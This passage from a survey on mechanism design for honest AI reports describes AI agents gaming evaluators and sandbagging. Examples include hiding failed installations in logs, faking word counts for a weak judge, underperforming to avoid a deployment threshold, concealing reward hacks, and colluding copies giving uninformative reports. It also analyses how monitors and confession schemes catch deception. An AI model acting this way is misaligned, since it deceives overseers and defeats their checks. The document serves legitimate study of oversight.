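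Suppose two AI agents each review a research summary. Half of all summaries are good, and each agent's impression is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their impressions match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So a report of "good" implies that the other agent will say "good" with probability 0.68, and a report of "bad" implies a probability of 0.32. The designer gives this implied prediction a Brier score.

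If both agents are honest, each expects a score of 1 − 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.78. If only one agent reports the opposite of its impression, it lowers its expected score by (0.68 − 0.32)², or about 0.13. An agent that says "good" without reading the summary expects about 0.72, so reading adds about 0.065. If reading takes effort that the agent values at 0.1, the designer can make reading worthwhile by doubling all the scores.

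The designer has to know the agents' prior beliefs. Suppose that before reading, one agent thinks 90% of summaries are good. After a bad impression, it still expects the other agent to say "good" with probability 0.62. That is closer to 0.68 than to 0.32, so it reports "good" anyway.

### When every agent says "good"

Honesty is an equilibrium in this example, but so is saying "good" every time. The table gives one agent's expected score:

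| This agent's strategy | The other agent is honest | The other agent always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Report its impression | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Report the opposite | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Always say "good" | 0.72 | 0.90 |

If the other agent always says "good", a report of "good" scores 1 − (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.90, and a report of "bad" scores about 0.54. So when both agents always say "good", neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Both score higher than honest agents and save the effort of reading, but the designer learns nothing about the summaries.

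The central weakness of peer prediction is that the designer sees only reports, so if one agent's reports no longer depend on what it saw, the other can earn a reward only by matching them. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that with two agents, one task and two possible answers, any rule that asks only for the agents' answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that gives the agents a higher reward.

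People do find these equilibria. In 2014, Alice Gao and three co-authors had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game and showed them what they could earn. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) recounts that the workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. Workers who had no incentive to tell the truth were more honest than those in the game. Other experiments found mostly truthful reports. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of these experiments offered many possible answers, which makes it harder for participants to settle on the same false one.

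*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) changes the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, but the designer must know the agents' shared prior beliefs. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that for a large class of rules that don't use this knowledge, some equilibrium in which agents swap labels always pays at least as much as honesty. If both reviewers say "good" when they mean "bad" and "bad" when they mean "good", their reports match exactly as often as honest ones.

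### Rewarding surprising agreement

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the designer to know the agents' prior beliefs, although the agents must all have the same ones. Each agent gives an answer and also predicts how the whole group will answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that more agents give it than the group predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

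Suppose a large group of agents like the two reviewers judges one good summary. About 80% of them say "good". Agents with a good impression predict that 68% will say "good", and those with a bad impression predict 32%. Prelec takes the geometric mean of these predictions, which is 58%, so "good" is surprisingly common and "bad" is surprisingly rare. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to its predicted frequency. An agent with a good impression can't be sure that the summary is good, but it expects a score of 0.13 for saying "good" and −0.43 for saying "bad".

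If every agent says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no longer surprising and both scores are zero. Honest agents average 0.13 for their answers but lose 0.13 for imperfect predictions, so they score higher only if the designer weights predictions less than answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that the serum's guarantee also formally requires infinitely many agents, though later versions work with small groups.

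Shnayder and colleagues use several tasks instead of asking for predictions, building on a 2013 rule by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh for questions with two possible answers. The designer picks one summary that both agents reviewed, the *bonus task*, and pays each agent 1 if their reports on it agree. The designer then picks two *penalty tasks*, compares the first agent's report on one with the second agent's report on the other, and deducts 1 if those agree. The agents don't know in advance which tasks will be the bonus and penalty tasks.

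Two honest reviewers agree on the bonus task with probability 0.68 and across the penalty tasks with probability 0.5, so each gets 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. If both always say "good", they always agree and get 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that guesses at random also gets 0 on average.

When a question has more than two possible answers, rewarding exact agreement can encourage misreporting. Suppose agents grade essays from 1 to 5, and when one agent would give a 1, its peer would often give a 2. The agents can then earn more by reporting 1 whether they would give a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. Exact agreement was safe to reward in only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and in none of those with more.

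Their solution, the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, the designer computes

Δᵢⱼ = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) × P(*j*),

and treats the pair as a match if Δᵢⱼ is positive. An honest agent's expected payment is then the sum of all the positive entries, and no strategy can collect more. An agent that ignores the task gets zero on average, because each row and column of Δ sums to zero. The mechanism cannot always stop agents from confusing similar answers. If "ape" and "monkey" match the same set of answers, an agent loses nothing by saying "ape" for both.

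The mechanism works with as few as two agents and three tasks if the designer knows which answers tend to occur together. Otherwise the designer has to learn this from reports on many tasks. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) later introduced a rule that needs only a fixed number of tasks.

### Shared shortcuts and occasional checks

These rules deter agents from ignoring the task, but not from reporting on the wrong feature of it. Suppose both reviewers say "good" whenever a summary is longer than average, and length is unrelated to quality. Their reports always match on the bonus task and match half the time across the penalty tasks, so each reviewer gets 0.5. Honest reviewers have to read the summaries and get only 0.18.

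Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that for any rule that relies only on reports, if the designer doesn't know how the agents' observations are distributed, there are cases where every agent does better by using a shared signal that takes little effort to observe. The designer cannot tell from the reports which feature the agents are reporting. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that agents don't gain from such shortcuts if the intended judgements vary enough from task to task and agree closely enough.

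Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend occasionally checking reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades some of the essays that students have graded. They compare two ways to reward the reports that nobody checks. The designer can use peer prediction, or pay a flat amount regardless of what the other agents said.

Flat pay for unchecked reports makes honesty worthwhile with fewer checks than peer prediction does. Suppose reading a summary takes an agent effort equivalent to 0.03 in pay, and the trusted evaluator is always right. The designer scores a checked report as before, but against the evaluator's judgements. An honest agent then expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from a check, while an agent that goes by length expects zero. If unchecked reports earn flat pay, honesty is worth the effort once the chance of a check exceeds 10%, whatever the other agents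 do. If peer prediction is used for unchecked reports instead, agents still do better by all going by length than by being honest unless the chance of a check is at least 56%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under natural conditions, flat pay never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction rules they examined. Peer prediction rewards agents for agreeing with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that reward. With flat pay, they only have to give each agent, considered alone, enough reason to report honestly. The researchers had also used a system of this kind to grade coursework in a large class over three years. Their proof assumes that someone can provide trusted judgements, which may not be possible for the most advanced work by AI agents.

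### Tests on language models

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question in free text. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer (the *target*) is, first alone and then after reading another participant's answer (the *source*). The source's score is

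log P(target | source) − log P(target).

An answer therefore scores well if it helps the expert predict what others wrote. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it doesn't have to judge whether the answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and withheld the correct answers from the scoring. In the training experiment, they first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

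They also tested whether scores could be used to distinguish honest models from models instructed to deceive. Direct grading did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms the expert's predictions more and gets a lower score. The trend was similar for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

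The results varied a lot between models and subjects. In one set of comparisons, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants. The best pairing had an expert larger than the participants, so a weaker expert isn't always better. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

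The first theorem shows that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts. With four possible answers and moderate differences in belief, its formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to keep the gain from lying to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. The theorems cover a single deceiver, not collusion.

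The first theorem's comparison between equilibria also depends on the expert adapting to what the participants do. If the expert expects honest reviewers like those in the earlier example, honest reviewers average 0.07, while two reviewers that always say "good" get 0.31 each. An expert that had learned that these two always say "good" would predict that answer before reading the source's, and the pair's score would fall to zero. Qiu and colleagues include a reward that would train experts to be accurate, but they did not use it in their experiments.

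Their first experiments on collusion varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. When the expert had 7 billion parameters, honest answers scored higher with one deceiver, but deceptive answers scored higher with two or three. A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, still favoured honest answers with two deceivers and gave mixed results with three. Even then, a single participant generally did better by answering honestly than by deceiving. The deceivers were following instructions rather than choosing a joint strategy to raise their scores, so agents that coordinate could be harder to deal with.

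### Unlimited rewards

The methods above assume that agents care only about their scores. If an agent gains 0.2 from praising a sponsor's summary, a penalty of 0.13 won't keep it honest. In theory, large enough rewards can outweigh such motives.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 how an auctioneer can use correlated information to take away bidders' information rent. The same idea works for the agents in an earlier section, whose task cost them either 2 or 4. The designer paid both types 4, so the low-cost agent kept a rent of 2. Suppose two agents each do such a task, and their costs match with probability 0.68. The designer pays 2 to an agent that reports a cost of 2. An agent that reports 4 receives 5.78 if the other agent also reports 4, and 0.22 otherwise.

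An agent with a cost of 4 expects the other agent's cost to match its own, so it receives 4 on average. An agent with a cost of 2 that claims 4 is betting against its own beliefs and expects to receive only 2, so it gains nothing by lying. A slightly larger bet would make honesty strictly better. The designer now pays each agent only its cost, on average.

The bets grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the costs match with probability 0.51, an agent that reports 4 must receive 53 or lose 47. People would refuse such a bet, or be unable to pay when they lost.

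Since an AI agent's reward need not cost money, the designer can make it as large as needed. Bergemann and colleagues use this to extend their theory, which deals with AI agents whose abilities and motives are unknown, to settings with several agents. They prove that if each agent's possible types hold different beliefs about the other agents, suitable rewards can support any policy the agents can carry out. The reward has three parts. The first is a proper score for predicting the other agents' reports, which makes each agent reveal its type. The second cancels the agent's private gain from the recommended action, and the third is an unlimited penalty that deters every other action.

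In their example, two agents are each of type H or L, and two states are equally likely. In state 1 both agents are H, and in state 0 one of them, chosen at random, is L. The designer wants both agents' actions to match the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. An H agent thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain the other is H. Under a quadratic score, an H agent expects to score 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it doesn't, and an L agent expects 1 and 7/9. Honest reports reveal the state, so the designer gets the right actions every time.

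The first of several conditions is that different types must have sufficiently different beliefs about other agents. If an agent could gain 1 elsewhere by misreporting, the designer has to multiply the score by about 4 when two types give probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32, but by 1,250 when they give 0.51 and 0.49. If agents' private information is unrelated, their beliefs about one another don't depend on their types, so no multiplier is large enough.

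The designer must also know what each type believes to turn a report into a prediction. Bergemann and colleagues contrast this with the work of Qiu and colleagues, in which the expert model supplies the probabilities. Agents from unfamiliar training runs may hold beliefs that no designer or expert can estimate well.

The other conditions are that the designer sees each action, so it can punish disobedience, and that the agent values reward enough for it to outweigh everything else it wants. Developers often limit the size of rewards to keep training stable, which would also limit these incentives.

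### Copies of one model

Copies of one model may satisfy the condition about beliefs especially well. Each copy has good reason to think that the others share its hidden bias, or its lack of one, so its beliefs about them reveal a lot about its own type.

But the same similarity makes it easy for copies to lie together. Suppose both agents in the last example always claim to be H. Each then scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest, and they always take action 1, which is wrong half the time. Either agent could raise its score to 1 by claiming to be L while the other still claimed to be H, so this is not an equilibrium. But two copies that reason alike may never make different choices, so neither can count on switching alone. They also don't need to communicate to coordinate.

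Copies can also make the same honest mistakes. If two copies read the same summary with the same instructions, their impressions may always match even though 20% of those impressions are wrong. Honest reports then get a perfect score, but the score doesn't measure their accuracy.

Using models from different developers makes both problems less likely. Qiu and colleagues found similar trends when the participants came from different model families, so their results did not depend on the participants being copies. Different models may still share a shortcut, such as preferring long answers, if they were trained on similar data. Occasional trusted checks can catch this. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest studying checks whose frequency depends on the reports, which could let a designer check more when agents agree suspiciously often.

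## Evaluators who see less than the agent

An occasional check by a trusted evaluator works only if the evaluator can tell good work from bad. Often the evaluator sees less of the work than the agent does, yet the designer bases the reward on the evaluator's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which output they will prefer. The developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

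A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it reports back, while the evaluator reads only a log. The agent's actions affect what the log contains and therefore the evidence from which the developer learns the reward.

### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave the first formal account of this problem. Their evaluator sees some observations *o* and forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), which is a probability for each course of events *s* that could have produced them. If *G*(*s*) is the true value of those events, the evaluator judges the observations to be worth

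*G*_obs(*o*) = ∑ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*).

The evaluator tends to choose whichever of two outputs has the higher perceived value, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. If the evaluator saw everything, enough of these choices would reveal *G* up to a constant, which does not affect which behaviour is best. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator did see everything, so it treats *G*_obs as *G* and trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks. More data would not help, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons. By contrast, the reward over-optimisation described earlier was milder with larger reward models.

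Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which perceived value exceeds true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. They then compare the trained agent with the agent that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained agent has a higher average overestimation error and looks better than the best agent.
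- *Overjustification* means that the trained agent has a lower average underestimation error but achieves less of the goal. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work informs the adviser better but uses the meeting badly.

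Their main theorem assumes that what the evaluator observes follows with certainty from what happened. If the agent that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best agent does not look best, then the best-looking agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that for any agent, on average,

perceived value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

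Compared with the best agent, the best-looking agent has a higher perceived value and a lower true value, so the gap between the two values is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the evaluator must overestimate the best-looking agent more or underestimate it less. More overestimation together with a higher perceived value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

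### Two software installations

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a toolkit that needs it. The driver is worth 1, a successful toolkit installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with its error messages switched off. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so we assume they subtract 6.

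The evaluator reads only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped after installing the driver, for a total value of 1, or failed to install the toolkit and hid the failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values this log at −2. A log that records a failure is worth −4, so hiding a failure makes the agent look better.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The table also includes a careless agent, not in the original example, that fails more often:

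| What the agent does after installing the driver | Chance of failure | Perceived value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the toolkit and logs everything | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs the toolkit and hides failures | 50% | 4.5 | 3 |
| Installs the toolkit carelessly and hides failures | 55% | 3.85 | 2.2 |
| Stops | – | −2 | 1 |

RLHF would select the careless agent over the open one, even though the careless agent fails more often and hides every failure. This would hold until the careless agent failed about 58% of the time. If the evaluator thought that a silent log had only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, that threshold would rise to about 70%.

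Hiding failures benefits the agent unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. But an evaluator that suspicious can lead the agent to attempt jobs it should skip. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so that the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the silent log at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it at −2.5 too, so the trained agent attempts the installation even though it will probably fail. This is overjustification, because the agent accepts a worse expected outcome to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

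In the other example, an agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and can then try to install a numerical library. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1, each with probability one half. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. If the evaluator is 90% confident that a log without errors means success, skipping the installation appears to be worth 5.5, while attempting it appears to be worth 2.75 on average. The trained agent therefore skips it to avoid the risk of a visible error. If the evaluator's confidence is only 10%, the agent tries to install the library but adds details to the log that the evaluator would rather not read.

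An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge it correctly on average. But training changes the agent's behaviour, so the evaluator's knowledge goes out of date. In the toolkit example, once the agent hides every failure, a silent log always means failure. An evaluator who learned this would value silence at −5, so the agent would do better to log its failures again.

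### Deception without intent

In the running example, the coordinator fixes a cutoff and an agent misstates its probability to reach it. But in RLHF, the evaluator's mistakes become part of the reward rule. The reward model learns to score silent logs highly, so the agent's proxy rewards silence. A silent log after a failure still counts as a misreport, because training favoured it for the reward it earned, but the agent need not understand that the log will mislead anyone.

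Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the evaluators gave it positive feedback. A simple controller can learn to place a hand where it looks right without having any concept of an evaluator.

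Longer training may make such habits more responsive to what the model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run, after giving each version different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases under one belief and 24% under the other. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying logs, showed a similar pattern.

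### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

If the developer knows what the evaluator believed, it can treat praise for the robot hand as evidence that grasping the ball is good, even though the hand was not grasping it. Lang and colleagues showed that the feedback then determines the true values except for an *ambiguity*, the set of all changes to those values that would leave the evaluator's choices the same.

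The toolkit example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the feedback. Both are actually worth 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 1 for a success with error messages on and 21 for a success with them off fit the feedback just as well. An agent trained on those values would switch off error messages, even though the developer had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

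Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator on four versions of their examples. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback had left an ambiguity in that case too.

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's exact beliefs, and people do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball or whether a proof is correct. The perceived value of an output is the sum of the values the evaluator places on each feature, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the observations to separate the features.

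The developer still doesn't know which features a person uses. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute set of features works if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the person's own features allow, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this set from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, and it moves part of the problem to a model whose representations the developer must trust.

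Evaluators can also be wrong about things other than what the agent did. *RLHS* (2025) examines evaluators who mispredict what will happen after they take an assistant's advice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do. For example, an evaluator might prefer a risky shortcut because they wrongly believe the agent can carry it out. The paper shows, in theory and in simulations, that such mistakes can lead to worse behaviour. In its human study, giving participants different information about an agent changed both their beliefs and their preferences.

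### A monitor that reads everything

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model, the *monitor*, to read the agent's full record of actions and point out deception. A fixed *verifier* checks the monitor's claims against the record. The monitor's reward is *c* for exposing real deception, zero for correctly finding none, and −*c* for making a false or unsupported claim or missing a deception. The agent's penalty is λ times the monitor's reward.

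In the toolkit example, hiding failures makes the agent look better by 1 on average, and the agent has a failure to hide half the time, so a penalty above 2 for each exposed failure would make open logging the better choice. Li and colleagues use a stricter general condition, which would require a penalty above 3. They prove that, with a large enough penalty and a perfect verifier, every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The result still holds if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average score for any claim is off by less than *c*/2 and the remaining penalty still outweighs the gain from deception. Errors this small cannot make a wrong claim score higher than a right one.

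Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and raised success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. It also worked when the monitor was less capable than the agent.

The method suits cases where a full record exists but the evaluator has no time to read it. It is less useful when the record lacks the relevant fact, such as whether the agent believed its own answer. The monitor and verifier must also understand what they read, and they may miss a subtle fraud even in a complete log.

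### Paying separately for a confession

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the evaluator question the agent, which knows more about its own work than the evaluator does. An agent rewarded for good work has a reason to hide its faults when questioned, so the method in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) rewards the answers separately from the work.

After the model has finished its main answer, a system message asks it for a *confession*. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for passing it and earn a second reward for admitting how it cheated.

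OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. Most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed, so they were honest errors rather than misreports. Li and colleagues object that the method depends on models recognising their own defects.

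In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

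*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same judge could reward cheating in the main answer but honesty in the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge of the main answer, so it earns more by cheating. Even if it could trick the confession judge 50% of the time, it would do better to confess whenever that judge accepted an honest confession more than 50% of the time. A model that cheated on purpose can easily show how it did so, which makes an honest confession easy for the judge to check.

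Google saw the opposite effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). The model was not hacking less, since signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.

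### What separate rewards leave unsolved

If the confession is rewarded separately from the task, the judge can catch fewer false denials and still make honesty the better choice. Suppose the model earns 1 when the judge accepts its confession as honest, and the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and catches a false denial with probability *f*. The model's expected reward is 0.9 for admitting a fault and 1 − *f* for denying it, so honesty earns more if the judge catches more than 10% of false denials. Now suppose the model also lost a task reward of 1 whenever it admitted a fault or was caught denying one. The expected reward for denial would then be 2(1 − *f*), and the judge would have to catch more than 55% of false denials.

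Separation weakens one of the four premises behind misreporting, the conflict of interest. Boutilier's compensation rule did the same by cancelling a forecaster's stake in the decision. But the judge of a confession still sees less than the agent, so training still rewards confessions that look honest. The 10% threshold also has to hold for every kind of fault that the model can distinguish. A model that knew which faults the judge always missed would get the most reward by denying those faults and admitting the rest.

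The judge is most likely to miss faults when the main answer is hard to evaluate. An admission directs the judge to specific evidence. A false denial such as "I followed every instruction" gives it nothing specific to check, so the judge may have to find the fault itself, and an evaluator who could do that reliably would have less need of a confession. The word-counting experiment is weak evidence about hard-to-evaluate answers, since a single miscounted sentence is enough to prove the fault.

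Confessions also cover only what the developer thought to ask. Barak and colleagues expect a model's written reasoning to be better at revealing problems nobody anticipated. In their first comparisons, a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the written reasoning, though many of these comparisons tested whether a hint or bias had influenced the model rather than whether it had misbehaved. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways people can't read.

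The promise not to hold a confession against the model applies only to the reward for that answer. OpenAI also wants to use confessions to monitor models and improve their training, so a model that looks beyond its immediate reward still faces the ratchet effect.

Barak and colleagues found that further training made models more likely to admit misbehaviour on most of their tests, but a sandbagging test showed an apparent decline. The instructions in that test included a warning that the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, which they consider borderline, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid triggering this rule. A designer who reads such a confession learns that the score is too low, but not why the model lowered it.

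## Whether present AI agents misreport when it pays

The reward rules in the earlier sections assume that an agent has an objective and chooses its reports to serve that objective. If present AI agents don't behave this way, a better rule may do little to make them honest. In 2026, several groups tested this assumption by placing language models in markets, auctions and games where the report that earns the most reward is known from theory.

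### The dispute over objectives

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that incentives built for self-interested people may not carry over to AI agents, and that the problem is often competence. A bonus works on an employee who wants money and can see how to earn it, but an AI agent may not want the reward or may not see how to earn it. In the running example, an agent that states 0.8 because it overestimates itself will still state 0.8 under a proper scoring rule.

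Bergemann and colleagues require only that the agent's choices look like the pursuit of an objective, and Rauba and colleagues treat multi-agent AI systems as principal–agent problems. Neither position fully answers Kolt, because an agent too confused to find the profitable report won't behave as the theory predicts, whatever its objective.

The practical question is then whether an agent's reports change when the payoffs change, and in the direction that pays. A single false report cannot settle this, and neither can a single honest one. It takes at least two rules, one that rewards honesty and one that rewards a lie:

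| Report when honesty pays | Report when a lie pays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | False, and profitable | The agent follows the incentive |
| Honest | Honest | The agent is honest, or it missed the profitable lie |
| False | False in the same way | The agent has a habit or misunderstands the rules |

Zhou and colleagues found that agents inflated their confidence reports mainly when they gained from doing so, which fits the top row. The evidence on other kinds of report is more mixed.

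### Rankings in matching markets

A matching market assigns people to places, such as pupils to schools, without using prices. Each applicant ranks the places, and the assignment rule determines whether an honest ranking is in the applicant's interest.

Suppose Ana prefers school X to Y and Y to Z. X prefers another applicant who has also ranked it first. Y prefers Ana to Ben, but Ben has ranked Y first. Under the *Boston* rule, each round's acceptances are final. By the time X has rejected Ana in the first round, Y has taken Ben, so she ends up at Z. She would have got into Y by falsely ranking it first. Under *deferred acceptance*, Y accepts Ben only provisionally and gives his place to Ana when she applies in the next round, so she doesn't lose Y by ranking X first. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for every applicant under this rule.

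Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran markets with five applicants and five places. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played the applicants. The prompt gave each applicant its own true preferences and everyone else's, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of preferences and market description.

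Both models ranked honestly almost every time under deferred acceptance and under random serial dictatorship, where applicants take turns choosing in a random order. Under the Boston rule they often submitted false rankings, and agents that did so often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. The models were therefore honest or dishonest depending on which benefited them. This is some of the clearest evidence that present models can adapt their reports to a rule, so their honesty under deferred acceptance is weak evidence about their character.

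The agents may have recalled the right answer from their training data instead of working it out. In their reasoning, they named the matching rules and mentioned dominant strategies, although the prompts included neither. Economics textbooks cover both deferred acceptance and the way to manipulate the Boston rule. It is less clear how well the agents would do under an unfamiliar rule.

*Top trading cycles*, a rule in which applicants in effect swap the priorities they hold at different schools, also makes honesty a dominant strategy, but Gemini ranked schools honestly only about 70% to 90% of the time. Since no false ranking can help an agent under this rule, its dishonest rankings were mistakes and not misreports in the strict sense.

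*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* first runs ordinary deferred acceptance. It then cancels applications that a school held provisionally and that caused someone else's rejection before the applicant lost the place anyway, and runs the procedure again. This gets some applicants a better place, but it also lets a few gain by lying about their preferences. In the two sets of preferences where lying could pay, 87% of the models' rankings were honest, compared with about 70% for people in an earlier experiment. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the figures were 95% for the models and about 55% for people.

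The 87% does not show that the models were more honest than people. When they lied under this rule, they often ended up with a worse place. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rule or reasoned too elaborately about it. Either way, a model may look honest only because it can't find the profitable lie.

GPT-5.2 also submitted more false rankings when the prompt described a job market than when it described admissions to high schools or nurseries, though the payoffs were the same. Hoshino and colleagues ran the model with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what it can do.

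### Bids in auctions

In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, for the same reason that quoting one's true cost was when two agents competed for a task. In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays its own bid, so each bidder should bid less than the item is worth to it. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere in a range starting at zero, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the bidder's value.

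Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, told five models to maximise expected profit and compared their bids with people's. They reconstructed the human bids from averages in published experiments, so the comparison is more reliable for the direction of errors than for their size. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid above their value. Claude 3.5 Haiku also erred upwards, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below their value. GPT-5-mini, which they added in a later revision, bid almost exactly its value.

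In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an open model, Gemma 3 27B, which they chose because these models still made enough errors to study. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49, and their bids missed those values by $3.20 on average. A bidder gains nothing in a second-price auction by underbidding to hide how much it wants the item, and further experiments suggest that the models underbid because they misunderstood the rule.

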